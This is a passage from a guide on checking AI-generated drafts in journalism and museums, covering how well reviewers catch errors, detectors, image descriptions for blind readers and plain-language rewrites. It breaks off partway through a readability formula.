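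The New York Times published a quotation that its reporter could have checked by opening a link. In April 2026 its Canada bureau chief quoted Pierre Poilievre, the leader of the Conservative Party, as denouncing "turncoats" in a March speech. According to the newspaper's explanation, reported in *The New York Times Got Caught Using AI Hallucinations in Its Reporting* (Cyca, 2026), the reporter had used an AI tool to find Poilievre's latest public remarks. The tool returned a link to a video of a speech and what looked like a transcript but was actually the tool's summary of his views. The corrected article quotes a speech from April instead.

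A real link next to a false quotation may be more dangerous than no link, because it looks as though someone has already checked the quotation. Somebody still had to play the video to check it. The correction says that the reporter should have checked what the tool returned. It doesn't mention the editors, although the paper's policy requires them to review everything it publishes. A reader looked up Poilievre's March speeches, couldn't find the remark and asked the reporter about it on Bluesky on 15 April. The paper published the correction on 1 May and blamed the delay on the reporter's not using Bluesky regularly.

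The closest case involving books is harder to catch. In February 2026 the Times published a book review by a freelancer, Alex Preston, who later admitted to having used AI to write parts of it. The tool had copied sentences and judgements from a Guardian review of the same book. Checking each claim against the novel would probably not have exposed the copying, because a competent critic's claims are likely to be true of the book. An editor can find this kind of copying only by comparing the text with what others have published. For a new book, that means reading a handful of reviews or searching for a few of the more distinctive sentences.

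### How often people catch errors

Most experiments test whether readers can tell machine text from human text. *Can Humans Tell?* (2026) collected 2,318 judgements of news texts from 1,054 participants, who rated human and machine writing almost identically. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) summarises earlier studies, including six experiments with 4,600 participants in which accuracy was 50–52%, about the same as guessing. In another study, training raised accuracy only to about 55%, though people who use language models for writing every day did much better.

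None of this measures how well people find errors. An editor who correctly guesses that a model wrote the swan label still doesn't know that 1836 is invented. But the results are a reason not to rely on a feeling that something is off. In the survey reported in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 58% of the people who had come across fabrications named poor content quality as the main sign. They could only describe the fabrications they had noticed, and they presumably missed the well-written ones.

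A small brain study, *How do Humans Process AI-generated Hallucination Contents* (2026), supports this. Researchers recorded the electrical brain activity of 27 people as they read generated text. Their brains responded differently to fabricated and accurate words only when they correctly recognised the fabrication. The researchers suggest that fluent, plausible text weakens a reader's sense of conflict. A simpler explanation is that people can't react to an error if they don't know the right answer. Either way, a reviewer who misses a fabrication probably gets no hint that she should look again.

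Long sessions make this worse. *Industrialized Deception* (2026) reports that participants' detection of fake news fell by 10.2 percentage points under sustained exposure, and that greater suspicion did not make them more accurate. Telling reviewers to be more sceptical may therefore achieve less than giving them shorter batches and the source documents. (Spotting fake news without a file is admittedly a different task from comparing a label with one.)

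Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, come closer to measuring review. They randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams at seven events in 2024. Each team had seven hours to reproduce the results of a published social science study, find errors in its code and data, and propose further statistical checks. The organisers had already found errors in some of the studies but had not made them public. Thirty-three teams worked without AI, 35 could use ChatGPT as they liked, and 35 had to work through ChatGPT and were not allowed to read the article, code or data themselves.

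| | No AI | AI-assisted | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams that reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |

Teams without AI found more than twice as many major errors (those that could affect the study's claims) as AI-assisted teams. This difference was statistically significant, but the differences in minor errors were not.

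On average, teams missed 85% of the known errors, and the study's estimates imply that even the teams without AI missed about 78%. The AI-assisted teams missed only about four percentage points more, a difference that could easily be chance. So the evidence that ChatGPT made people less observant comes mainly from the count of major errors.

The task resembles editing in that qualified people compared a finished product with the material behind it, under a time limit, without knowing where the errors were. But the experiment tested whether a model helps reviewers search for errors, not whether they trust a machine's draft too much, because people had written the faulty code. The teams also had two other tasks to complete, every participant became a co-author however well the team did, and the models were GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which are now well out of date. An error in a data merge is also much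 harder to find than a missing question mark on a label, so the result doesn't show that curators miss 78% of mistakes.

The AI-led teams, the most useful comparison for a publisher, found the fewest errors. They knew the study only through the model's account of it, much like a reviewer who asks a chatbot whether the label agrees with the file without opening it. There is also reason to be careful with claims about saved time. In focus groups afterwards, AI-assisted participants said that ChatGPT had sped things up, but their teams took 93 minutes on average to reproduce the results, against 82 for teams without it, a difference that may be due to chance.

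### Errors left after one reviewer, or two

These experiments don't give a catch rate for cultural texts, so the following figures are assumptions. Suppose 200 drafts contain 100 errors and a reviewer catches 70% of them. The residual errors number 30. If a second, independent reviewer also catches 70% of whatever is left, 9 remain. In general, N errors and k independent reviewers who each catch a share c leave

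N × (1 − c)^k

and a third reviewer would reduce the 9 to about 3.

Reviewers tend to miss the same errors, mainly because some errors are hard for everyone to catch. Suppose a draft has 100 errors, 60 easy and 40 hard, and each reviewer catches 90% of the easy ones and 40% of the hard ones. The first reviewer catches 70 errors (54 easy and 16 hard), and 24 of the 30 she misses are hard. The second reviewer, working separately, catches about 15 of those 30, so about 15 remain, compared with 9 if the second reviewer had also caught 70%.

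The two readers usually know about each other, which makes the result worse. A second reader who sees a respected colleague's initials on a label tends to read less carefully. If she catches half as many errors as usual, about 22 errors remain. The first reader may also be less careful, because someone else will check the text after her. The Sun-Times list passed through a freelancer, a syndicate and a newspaper company, and the company relied on a check by the syndicate that it had never confirmed.

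Extra readers can't catch errors in the file itself, like the jug's date, and each additional reader spends more time per error caught than the one before. At 40 minutes a text, each full reading of the 200 drafts takes about 133 hours. The first reader removes an error every 1.9 hours. In the version with easy and hard errors, the second reader needs nearly 9 hours per error. Most institutions can't justify a second reading for every label, but they might for texts where a mistake would hurt someone.

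A second reader is more useful if she does a different job from the first, because the two are then less likely to miss the same things. The first reader could trace the draft's claims. The second could start with only the file, list what the label must mention, and then compare her list with the draft.

### Judging first, and seeing the evidence

A publisher can also make the reviewer more independent of the draft. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos found in a 2021 paper, cited by Brodeur and colleagues, that making people think before they can accept a machine's answer can reduce overreliance on AI. They call this "cognitive forcing". A simple version is to have the reviewer of the swan sign write down her own list before she sees the draft. This takes a few minutes per text, so a hurried editor will skip it unless the software withholds the draft until she has typed something. She can still type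 nonsense, but there will be a record of it.

Software can also put the evidence next to each claim. *Towards an Interactive Evidence-RAG Peer-Review Workspace for the Journal of Digital History* (Guérard, Almasi and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype for handling peer reviewers' comments on submitted articles. It separates the comments, retrieves five passages from the article for each one, and uses a model to judge whether the passages support the comment. The editor sees the comment, the passages and the model's verdict together, and the software stores the editor's decision separately from that verdict. Applied to a museum label, the same method would check each of the label's claims against passages from the file.

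In a preliminary test on three articles, editors judged 56 of 80 model verdicts correct, 13 mostly correct, 3 partly correct and 8 incorrect. With one in ten incorrect, the verdicts are useful as prompts for editors but can't replace their decisions. The test didn't compare editors working with and without the prototype, so it is still unknown whether the prototype helps them catch more errors.

The software measured how closely the retrieved passages resembled each comment. Comments that the model rated as only partly supported had slightly closer matches than those it rated as fully supported. This matters more for publishers than the overall score. A passage can be about the right subject without proving the point, like the account book entry about Hale painting at the Swan. Guérard and colleagues therefore give the most weight in their confidence score to how specifically a passage addresses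 the comment. They also found that the software sometimes failed to retrieve the necessary evidence, and that comments combining several points needed to be split up.

An interface like this could also weaken a review. It shows passages only for claims the draft makes, so it wouldn't have shown the reviewer the repainted neck, which the draft left out. If those passages look sufficient, she has less reason to open the whole file, where she could have seen the omission. A museum using this design should keep the first reading of the file as a separate step. It could also hide the model's verdict until the editor has recorded her own.

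### Seeded errors

Errors planted to measure a reviewer's catch rate can also show roughly how many real errors she has missed. She should know that somebody plants them, but not where. Suppose a colleague plants 20 errors in a batch and the reviewer catches 14 of them, along with 35 real ones. If she catches 70% of both kinds, the batch contained about 50 real errors, and about 15 remain.

With only 20 planted errors, this estimate is rough. Finding 14 of them is compatible with a true catch rate from about 48% to 86%, which would leave 6 to 38 real errors. Planting more errors or combining the results of several batches would narrow the range.

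The estimate also depends on planting errors about as hard to find as real ones. Published corrections are a good source because an editor has already missed the errors they describe. *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text* (2026) used newspaper corrections to sort human errors into types and to test how well models detect them. But corrections cover only errors that somebody eventually noticed, and they come from human writing, so the colleague should add errors that models are prone to, such as dropping a "probably" or citing a real source that doesn't support the sentence.

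### A second model as checker

A second model can compare every claim with the file without fatigue but, like a second curator, it can miss the same errors as the first. Given the documents on the inn sign, a current model would quite likely flag that none of them mentions 1836. It might still accept Hale as the painter, because the account book makes that plausible and it was trained on much the same writing as the model that produced the draft.

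The published tests are still small. In *CitePrism*, Mahesh, Gowda and colleagues (2026) built a tool that scores how relevant each reference is to the passage that cites it, and tried it on one engineering manuscript with 104 references. At the chosen setting, it flagged every reference that people had judged irrelevant, plus others that were fine. Its overall agreement with the human judgements was moderate, at 0.43 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. This setting suits a first pass, because an editor can dismiss a false alarm in a minute, while a missed fault may end up in print.

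However, the tool uses only the abstracts of the cited works, so it could easily pass an article that is relevant but doesn't contain the information attributed to it. Citations like this were the most common fault in the Wikipedia articles that Wiki Education reviewed.

*Hallucination to Truth* (2025), a review of research on automated fact-checking, cites studies in which people became worse at telling true claims from false ones after a language model had helped them check. It also warns that a fabrication at any stage, for instance when the system retrieves evidence, can spoil the final verdict. Together with the fall in major errors that Brodeur and colleagues found, this suggests using an automatic checker in addition to the reviewer's own checks, never in place of them. The reviewer looks again at any claim the checker flags and still traces every claim she would have traced without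 it. This saves no time, but it can catch errors that a tired person misses.

### Detectors for incoming work

AI-text detectors such as Pangram are of little use for a museum's own drafts, since the staff already know that a model wrote them. They are useful for checking submissions from freelancers, syndicates or guest authors that are supposed to be written by a human.

Press Gazette, a British trade publication for journalists, scans its articles and photographs before publication with MadeByHumans, a tool that combines several AI detectors. If the tool finds signs of AI, an editor has to override the warning before the article can go out. The tool keeps a record of the checks, and articles that pass carry a "human made" badge. Press Gazette describes itself as "independently verified", but it owns half of the venture that makes the tool. Its announcement gives no figures for accuracy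 or false alarms.

False alarms matter a great deal when most contributors are honest. Suppose a magazine receives 500 submissions a year, 50 of them machine-written, and a detector catches 90% of those while wrongly flagging 2% of human work. It flags 45 machine texts and 9 human ones, so one flag in six is false. If only 10 of the 500 are machine-written, it flags 9 of them and about 10 human texts, so a flagged text is more likely to be human than machine-written. Combining detectors can raise or lower the false alarm rate. If three detectors each wrongly flag 2% of human texts, independently of one another, flagging a text when any one of them does raises the rate to nearly 6%. Flagging it only when all three do makes false alarms very rare but misses more machine text.

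Wiki Education's experience is encouraging, because Pangram flagged none of its articles from before ChatGPT. Other demonstrations are weaker evidence. CityNews' *Byline or bot?* (2026) reports that the company Originality.ai analysed just over 200 articles by "Geneviève Tremblay", a virtual reporter on a Canadian website, and identified them as AI-generated. The site already labels her profile as AI-generated, and the test included no human articles, so it couldn't show whether the tool wrongly flags human writing.

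An editor can't decide what to do from a detector's score alone, even when the score is correct. Tobitt reports that in August 2026 Pangram rated a Financial Times column by the Harvard economist Ricardo Hausmann as 79% AI. The newspaper added a note that AI had condensed a longer draft, against the newspaper's rules. Pangram also rated a Wall Street Journal article by the investor Stanley Druckenmiller as 100% AI. He said that he now writes everything with AI but denied that it had written the whole piece, and the Journal defended the article as his genuine opinion. A detector responds to wording, so it can't show whose argument the words express. A magazine has to decide beforehand whether it cares about who wrote the words or whose argument they express, and tell its contributors.

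An editor should therefore respond to a flag by talking to the writer about the piece, and can ask for notes, earlier drafts and sources. In *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race*, a survey of 230 publications and institutional records on scholarly publishing, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) warn that safeguards shift work and risk from one group to another. Here the risk falls on an honest freelancer who has kept no drafts and needs the fee. The magazine should at least tell her what it suspects before rejecting her work.

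Ordinary identity checks have also caught people whose text got through. CityNews describes how Canadian outlets removed the work of "Daniel Robson", who appeared not to be a real person. The editor of Policy Options, who had dealt with Robson, was alarmed to hear that he had refused a video call with a Turkish newspaper. According to Tobitt, the Mississippi Free Press had already published a contributor's column when it became suspicious because the name on the invoice didn't match. A short call before a contributor's first commission would be less trouble than discovering the problem after publication.

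A draft that scores low on an AI detector still needs its sources checked, because human writers also invent details. Cyca gives the example of Jayson Blair, who left the New York Times in 2003 after regularly doing so in his reporting. Any accurate detector would have classified his articles as human-written.

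## Describing images for blind and low-vision readers

A sighted visitor may notice that a label is wrong by looking at the object, but a blind visitor usually has nothing to compare a painting's description with, so she needs someone else to have checked it. Yet image descriptions are among the texts that museums are most willing to publish before anyone has read them. Museum collections are enormous, and many museums had described few or none of their online images, as Purvis, Renfer and Demarest (2024) acknowledged in *Bringing the Future of Accessibility Forward with AI-Assisted Image Descriptions*.

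### What a good description does

Alt text sits in the code of a web page, where sighted readers don't see it. If an image has no alt text, the screen reader skips it, according to Vision and Art Project's *Alt Text*. Some screen readers announce the file name instead, which is rarely better. Alt text interrupts whatever the reader was listening to, so it has to be short. Getty's *Alt Text*, a guide for digital books, suggests that fewer than forty words are usually enough. It also advises against repeating the caption, since the screen reader reads that aloud too.

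A long description is a separate text that readers can open if they want more detail. The National Gallery of Art in Washington asks its authors for 100 to 300 words. The Cleveland Museum of Art limits descriptions to 75 words and uses the same text for both the short and long descriptions.

The painting *The Northern Whale Fishery: The "Swan" and "Isabella"* (c. 1840), in the National Gallery of Art, is a useful test. A poor description might read:

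> A majestic painting of ships in a serene winter landscape.

Nothing here is clearly false, so a hurried reviewer could approve it. But the reader doesn't learn how many ships there are or what is happening, and two of the ten words tell her how to feel. An adequate version gives her the main contents:

> Three sailing ships among icebergs, with seals and polar bears nearby.

This would do in a list of search results. On the painting's own page, it turns a whale hunt into a wildlife scene. A good version still needs fewer than forty words:

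> Three sailing ships float in calm arctic water among broken ice. Men haul slabs of whale blubber up the side of the nearest ship. Seals, walruses, narwhals and two polar bears are close by.

The Gallery's own long description, reprinted in Vernon Systems' *The art of writing descriptions*, runs to nearly 300 words. It adds the lavender undersides of the clouds, a polar bear nose to nose with her cub, and more ships fading into the haze. A person wrote it with obvious care, but it doesn't mention the blubber until about halfway through, so a listener who stops before then will know about the hunt only from the title.

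The Gallery asks its human writers to begin with the subject, the orientation and the medium, then follow a path around the work. Its automatic descriptions don't always do this. National Gallery of Art's *Mavis Pusey* includes what Fakewhale identifies as an automatic description of the lithograph *Untitled (Abstract)* (1963). The description doesn't mention that the work is a print, and it says the black shapes "are cut out and layered", which would be true of a collage. A blind reader who then hears "lithograph on wove paper" has to work out which statement to believe.

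### Why context decides what to mention

Roselli (2022) points out in *AI-Generated Images from AI-Generated Alt Text* that the right alt text for an image can depend on where the image appears. The description of the arctic painting should start with the men and the blubber in an article on whaling, but with the sky in an article on how painters handled clouds. If the image is only a link to the ticket page, the reader needs to know where the link goes. If it is a decorative strip at the top of the page, the editor should leave the alt text empty so that the screen reader skips it.

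A model that receives only the image has none of this information. Cleveland attaches each description to a particular photograph of an object, because a description of a statue's front would be wrong for a photograph of its back. This is a good way to avoid describing the wrong view, but the same description then appears wherever the photograph is used. An editor who places the photograph in an article should be able to replace the description there without changing the collection's own.

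Museums also disagree about interpretation. Cleveland tells its writers to leave out emotion and meaning. Zhong, Jiang and Ringland (2026), in *Access to Interpretation*, object that brief, objective descriptions suit everyday images but work poorly for paintings, because so much of a painting's meaning comes from its composition, colour and light. They would allow interpretation if the writer ties it to something visible. Instead of "a lonely woman", the writer could say that a woman looks isolated because she sits at the edge of a large, almost empty room.

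This rule is useful for machine drafts because a reviewer can check whether the room is almost empty but has nothing to check "lonely" against. It takes more words, though, and a model told to interpret will probably do so even where the picture offers little support. A museum might therefore reserve interpretation for descriptions that a person will read before publication.

### Race, gender, disability and nudity

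The National Gallery of Art asks writers to describe the skin colour, rather than the race, of every person in a picture. Pratt Institute's *Implementing Alt Text Accessibility at the Leslie-Lohman Museum* explains that students writing alt text for the New York art museum addressed race and age only when the context made it appropriate. That approach saves words, but writers have to decide when skin colour is relevant, and many will think of it only when someone isn't white, which leaves listeners to assume that everyone else is white. The Gallery's rule avoids this problem, and one sentence can describe the skin colour of a whole group.

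The Gallery allows exceptions, especially for black-and-white photographs. Its examples include Roy DeCarava's *Mississippi freedom marcher, Washington, D.C.*, where race is central to the subject and a listener would learn very little from a shade of grey.

Doore, Istrati and colleagues' *Images, Words, and Imagination* (2024) reproduces a GPT-4 description of a painting that opens with "a stylized portrait of a figure with deep ebony skin" and calls the face serene. Under the Gallery's rules, "figure" should be "person". "Serene" is a guess about mood, and "dark brown" would be plainer than "deep ebony". GPT-4 is several generations old, but a museum can still use the example to test a newer model.

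The Gallery tells authors to acknowledge when gender is ambiguous and explain why, or to avoid assigning one. A model needs this instruction because it may otherwise infer a gender from hair or clothing. An earlier interview study, *"It's Complicated"*, cited in *Unseen City Canvases* (2026), examined this problem with screen reader users who were people of colour, non-binary or transgender. A wrong guess misrepresents the person in the image, but leaving out appearance altogether withholds information that sighted people see at a glance.

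Disability calls for the same restraint. A writer can mention a crutch or a wheelchair as plainly as a hat, but shouldn't diagnose the person using it or call anyone "confined" to a wheelchair. The description "a man holding a white cane" keeps to what a photograph shows, whereas "a blind beggar" infers both that he is blind and that he begs. If those details come from the title, the description needn't repeat them, because the screen reader will read the title anyway.

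Cleveland discourages writers from censoring offensive content, so that blind visitors get the same information as sighted ones. This applies to nudity too. A model may leave out nudity that the museum wants described, since developers train many commercial systems to avoid sexual content. Before a large run, staff should test the instruction on a few dozen nudes and check the descriptions for omissions as well as mistakes.

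### How blind and low-vision people judge AI descriptions

In a University of Maryland study, 11 blind people used Be My AI, an app that describes photographs and answers questions about them, in daily life for 10 days. Robinson (2026), in *App's AI 'Eyes' for Blind Users Fall Short*, reports that the researchers analysed 418 interactions. Participants typically asked questions of 10 to 20 words and got answers more than ten times as long. The app opens every conversation with a full description of the photograph, even for a participant who only wanted to find her keys. More than half the participants called this a serious problem.

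By contrast, *ArtInsight* (2025) introduces a system that describes children's drawings to blind or low-vision relatives, and tests it with five families. The families found its descriptions more useful than Be My AI's and preferred them partly because they were longer and written with art in mind.

These results are compatible because a person looking for keys wants one fact, while a grandfather with a child's drawing has time and wants to talk about it. Museum readers may have either need. Someone searching for a particular print needs to rule out others quickly, but may want to spend longer with it once she finds it. This supports providing short alt text with a longer description available. However, neither sample is large enough to show what most blind readers want, and neither study took place in a museum.

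Neither study set out to count the false descriptions that people believed. A child can correct the system when it mistakes her dog for a horse, but someone browsing a museum's website has no one beside them to do that. The most relevant evidence is a 2017 study by MacLeod, Bennett and colleagues, cited in *CANVAS* (2026). They observed six blind or visually impaired people using automatic captions of social media images. The participants trusted the captions a great deal. When a caption didn't fit the post around it, they tended to imagine details that would reconcile the two.

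In a second experiment with 100 participants, people were more likely to suspect a caption when its wording stressed the chance of error. Today's captions are much more accurate than the short, clumsy ones of 2017, but they are also more fluent, which probably makes the remaining errors harder to suspect. A museum that wants readers to be careful should therefore tell them both that a machine wrote the description and that it may be wrong.

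Automatic scores can't replace readers' judgements. Doore and colleagues asked blind and low-vision people which of several descriptions of an artwork they preferred and why, then evaluated captioning models. They discuss a mismatch between the information that makes a description accessible and the metrics engineers use to measure its quality. Cleveland's matching score is this kind of metric. The adequate version of the whaling scene would probably score well, because it mentions only things that are in the picture.

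### What the law requires

Most accessibility law relies on the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG), which the World Wide Web Consortium publishes. At the lowest of its three levels, version 2.2 (October 2023) requires every image that isn't decorative to have a text alternative that serves the same purpose. If an image is mainly meant to create a sensory experience, the text only has to identify it. Many paintings arguably fall into this category, so "Oil painting of whaling ships" might comply. WCAG also doesn't require a person to write or check the text, so a museum can meet the standard with descriptions that are barely useful.

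In the European Union, the European Accessibility Act has applied since 28 June 2025. It covers certain products and services, including e-books and online shops, so it affects publishers and museums' online ticket sales more than museums' collection pages. Service providers with fewer than ten staff are exempt if their annual turnover or balance sheet total is no more than €2 million. A separate 2016 directive on public websites covers museums that count as public bodies. It exempts some reproductions of heritage items, for instance when no affordable automatic method can extract the text of a manuscript. That exemption will become harder to claim as handwriting recognition improves.

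In the United States, the Americans with Disabilities Act forbids museums open to the public from discriminating, but the federal government has set no technical web standard for private ones. In April 2024, the Justice Department adopted WCAG 2.1 at the middle level, AA, for state and local governments, including the museums they run. The original deadlines were 24 April 2026 for governments of at least 50,000 people and 26 April 2027 for smaller ones. Museums should confirm the current dates, because the department can postpone them.

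Practice still falls well short of these rules. The National Gallery of Art's *Web Accessibility Statement*, last updated in April 2025, describes the site as partially conformant with WCAG 2.2 AA and lists images without alt text among the known problems.

### How museums organise the work

Before museums used AI models to describe images, they trained people to write the descriptions. The National Gallery of Art began in the summer of 2020 with 30 authors from 25 departments. They wrote sample descriptions, got feedback and edited drafts together in workshops. Vernon Systems reports that the Gallery eventually trained more than 130 authors, with about 20 active at any one time, and that 1,200 descriptions were online.

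The Amon Carter Museum in Texas has a similar programme. Padilla (2025), in *Behind the Image*, describes two ten-week sessions a year in which about 20 staff each write alt text for at least 50 images, or at least 2,000 images a year in total. The museum has more than 73,000 images online. At the minimum rate, describing them all would take about 36 years, not counting new acquisitions.

The National Gallery of Art has since moved to publishing its more than 140,000 automatic descriptions before staff review them. Fakewhale reports that the Gallery marks them as automatic and invites readers to report errors, and that staff plan to review all of them, starting with the most-viewed images. The Gallery's own account, in the MCN conference programme, confirms that staff keep collecting feedback after publication but doesn't mention the order of review.

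This seems to conflict with the Gallery's ban on unsupervised AI, which was still in force in April 2026. However, Robert Stein's slides for the Museum Publishing Digital Interest Group listed ways to reduce the risk, including caveats that AI-written content may be biased or unreliable. The Gallery appears to have chosen that option for its published descriptions. Perhaps the policy has changed, or the Gallery counts its testing before launch as supervision.

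Cleveland also published most of its descriptions without anyone reading them first, but people wrote the first 1,600, according to Infobae's *Los museos recurren a la IA para redefinir los recorridos* (2026). The museum had developed its style guide with Prime Access Consulting, a firm led by disabled experts. It then suspended the project for more than a year because the available models couldn't follow the guide. In 2025 it resumed with Google's Gemini and gave the model human-written descriptions as examples. Its databases let staff replace a generated description with a human one, but prevent generated descriptions from replacing human ones. Other museums should adopt the same restriction, because otherwise the next time they generate descriptions, they could erase years of corrections.

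Norway's Nasjonalmuseet is running a more limited pilot, in which staff can correct each generated description in an editing tool. The search system then updates, so an object wrongly described as a sheep stops appearing in searches for sheep. The museum puts its label for generated text in the alt text, so blind readers hear it with the description. It also tests alt text with people with visual impairments.

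Nasjonalmuseet says only that staff "can review" the image descriptions. An editing tool lets them change a text but doesn't ensure that anyone opens it. The museum also assigns responsibility for interpretation and final use to "the museum and the user". A sighted user can perhaps accept a share of that responsibility by looking at the picture, but a blind user can't, so the museum should keep all the responsibility for accuracy.

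At the Mead Art Museum at Amherst College, students revise ChatGPT's draft image descriptions before readers receive them. Hruba (2024) explains in *Innovating Access* that this work began after GPT-4 became available in 2023. The students check facts, edit for style, do research and record the narration. Hruba (2026) adds that museum and technology staff supervise them jointly and that expert help from the museum remains essential for accuracy and cultural sensitivity. The museum can also print the descriptions or link to them with QR codes in the gallery. According to Agrawal, Fernandez and colleagues (2026), students also help design the workflow and its evaluation.

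The Mead's arrangement is the closest of these to ordinary editing, and it teaches students not to trust a text just because it reads well. It requires students and staff time to supervise them, which few museums have. Hruba's conference abstracts don't include how many descriptions the students finished or how often they had to correct the model, so another museum can't yet work out what the method would cost.

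The Pinacoteca di Brera in Milan uses AI for a much smaller task. In a trial that opened to visitors on 13 October 2026, smart glasses recognise paintings and play recorded descriptions of them. Panorama's *Brera, al museo con gli occhiali che parlano* reports that the museum's education service and an association for people with low vision wrote the descriptions, and that volunteer readers tried them out before certification. Visitors can therefore rely on the descriptions, although the trial covers only eight paintings.

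### Reviewing 140,000 descriptions

If a reviewer needs three minutes to check a description against its image and correct it, reviewing 140,000 descriptions takes 7,000 hours, or about four years of full-time work for one person. Reviewing only the 5,000 most-viewed takes 250 hours, or six to seven weeks.

Starting with the most-viewed images makes sense if a few images get most of the views. If the top 5,000 account for 60% of views, each hour spent describing them covers about 40 times as many views as an hour spent on the rest. A museum can check its own figures first.

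However, most of those views come from sighted people, and ordinary web statistics can't reliably show who uses a screen reader. A model is also most likely to describe famous works correctly, because its training text probably contained many accounts of them. The reviewer may spend her 250 hours confirming good descriptions while the worst ones are on pages few people visit. Fakewhale adds that teachers and researchers can use reliably described works more easily, which brings those works more views and keeps them ahead in the queue.

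A random sample gives every image the same chance of being checked, and 300 descriptions take only 15 hours. If the reviewer finds no serious error in them, the museum still can't conclude that there are none. With a true error rate p, the chance of a clean sample is

(1 − p)^300

which is about 5% when p is 1%. The museum can therefore be fairly confident that the rate is no higher than about 1%, but 1% of 140,000 is 1,400 seriously wrong descriptions. If the reviewer catches only 70% of the serious errors she sees, the limit rises to about 2,000. To bring it down to 140, she would need a clean sample of 3,000, which takes 150 hours, and she would have to miss nothing.

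A random sample also works poorly when errors cluster in a small group of images. Suppose photographs of identifiable people make up 2% of the collection, or 2,800 images. A sample of 300 will contain about six of them, enough to reveal only very common faults. The museum should draw a separate sample from such a group or, if errors there could hurt someone, review the whole group. Reviewing all 2,800 images at three minutes each would take 140 hours.

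A museum with about 400 hours could combine these methods. Staff would first read the descriptions in the random sample (15 hours), then those for photographs of people (140 hours), and spend the remaining 245 hours on nearly all of the 5,000 most-viewed images. The sample should come first because it may reveal a fault in the instruction, such as one that makes the model call every print a painting. Correcting the instruction and generating the batch again would do more good than months of editing. Staff also need to reserve some time to answer the reports readers send through the feedback form.

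### Publishing before review

The argument for publishing descriptions before checking them is that blind readers have already waited decades. A museum that describes only what it can check will describe mainly famous works, so blind visitors will get an even narrower history of art than sighted visitors do. If 1% of descriptions are seriously wrong, a wrong one would have to do 99 times as much harm as a correct one does good to cancel the benefit, which is hard to imagine for most still lifes and landscapes.

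Sighted staff usually make this estimate, though, and they don't suffer the consequences of an error. A reader who discusses a painting with friends and learns that she has described a person who isn't there may stop trusting all the descriptions on the site, including the correct ones. Errors also spread because, as Fakewhale points out, search engines index descriptions, teachers copy them, and other systems may summarise them without the label. Asking readers to report mistakes helps less here than usual, because the people who depend on the text are the least able to check it against the image.

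A newer objection is that a blind reader can already get an unreviewed description of almost any image from an app like Be My AI. A museum that publishes unreviewed descriptions of its own adds some convenience and perhaps a better style, but its authority may lead readers to assume that somebody has checked them. On the other hand, a model with a good style guide and tested examples will probably do better than a general app, and a reader browsing hundreds of works shouldn't have to query an app about each one.

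Museums can also use generated descriptions without showing them to anyone. The Metropolitan Museum of Art uses them as an input to search across 550,000 objects, according to MCN. An error may lead to a poor search result, but nobody hears a false description of a painting. This is a sensible first stage for a museum that doesn't yet trust its model, though it still leaves blind readers without descriptions.

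Publishing first seems justified for ordinary images if the museum has already read a random sample and includes a warning in the text that screen readers read aloud. It should hold back images of sacred objects, identifiable people and violence until someone has checked them. It should also pay blind and low-vision people to help decide which errors count as serious before anyone marks the sample.

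The most practical danger is that staff never do the review. An empty field on the website shows that work remains, but after publication every page looks finished, and a manager who needs to cut 250 hours from the budget will take them from the review. The museum should publish how many descriptions staff have checked, with a date for the first 5,000, so that readers can see if the work has stopped.

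## Making simpler and translated versions

A simpler or translated version usually starts from a text that someone at the institution has already approved. This makes it easier to check than an image description, because the reviewer can compare the two texts. But the most common faults are omissions, such as a missing "probably", which nobody can spot by reading only the new version. The editor in charge may also be unable to read a translation.

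### Plain language and easy language

Plain language is for the general public, while easy language is for people who find reading comprehension difficult. ISO's *Plain language*, an international standard published in June 2023 as ISO 24495-1, defines plain language as wording, structure and design so clear that the intended readers can easily find what they need, understand it and use it. The International Plain Language Federation's *ISO plain language standard* lists the standard's four principles as relevant, findable, understandable and usable. The standard's advice on wording is general (choose familiar words, write concise sentences), and it gives more weight to how well readers can use a document than to readability formulas.

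Easy language has stricter rules, which differ from one language to another. Germany has had national recommendations, DIN SPEC 33429, since March 2025 (Beyer and Nietzio, *Empfehlungen für Deutsche Leichte Sprache*, 2025). *Ratgeber Leichte Sprache, Heft 1*, from the labour ministry (Bundesministerium für Arbeit und Soziales), explains the rules for writing and testing and is itself in easy language. It splits long German compounds with hyphens, which would be little use in English. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) lists the readers of easy-language texts as people with intellectual disabilities, poor literacy or little command of the language. *SimplifyMyText* (2025) puts the number of people in Germany who have trouble reading at 10 to 17 million, though many of them may need only plain language.

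One text can rarely serve both groups. ISO says that the primary audience takes priority when readers' needs conflict, so a museum that wants to reach both should write two versions. It probably needs far fewer texts in easy language. *Ratgeber Leichte Sprache, Heft 2* (Bundesministerium für Arbeit und Soziales, May 2025) advises against a button that automatically turns a whole website into easy language. Readers then get too many texts, can't find the ones they need, and may rely on text that nobody has checked. A larger batch of image descriptions gives blind readers access to more of the collection, but people who read easy language also need the museum to choose a few useful texts for them.

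### One paragraph, simplified twice

In an invented example, a museum has this text beside a painted panel:

> This panel comes from an altarpiece in the convent of St Clare. Most scholars attribute it to Margarethe Voss, although some believe that her brother Anton, who ran the family workshop, painted it. The nuns sold the panel, probably in 1803, because a new tax on church property had left them unable to repair their roof.

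A model rewrites it in plain language:

> This painting comes from the convent of St Clare. Margarethe Voss painted it. Her brother Anton ran the workshop. The nuns sold the painting in 1803. There was a new tax on church property. The convent roof needed repairs.

The simpler version leaves out the dispute over who painted the panel, so Anton appears only as a relative with a job. It also presents the date of the sale as certain. The loss of a causal link is harder to spot. The model split one long sentence into three, and a reader could easily think that the tax and the roof had nothing to do with the sale. A reviewer who checked the claims one at a time would approve all three, so reviewers have to check the links between claims as well.

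An editor can restore everything without using a hard word:

> This painting comes from the convent of St Clare. Most experts think that Margarethe Voss painted it, but some think it was her brother Anton. The nuns sold the painting because a new tax left them too poor to mend their roof. This was probably in 1803.

A readability formula gives this version a worse score than the faulty one. The Flesch-Kincaid formula estimates how many years of American schooling a text requires:

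0.39 × (words ÷ sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables ÷ words) − 15.59

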